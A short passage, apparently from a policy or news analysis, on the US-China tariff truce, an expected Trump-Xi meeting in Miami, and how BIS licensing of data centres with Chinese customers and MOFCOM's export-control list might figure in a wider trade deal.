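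Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the truce in their tariff dispute runs until 10 January 2027. By then BIS should have begun to receive licence applications from data centres with Chinese customers, and MOFCOM will probably still be working on its final list. Either government could offer leniency in a wider trade deal if the two stop excluding export controls from their talks.
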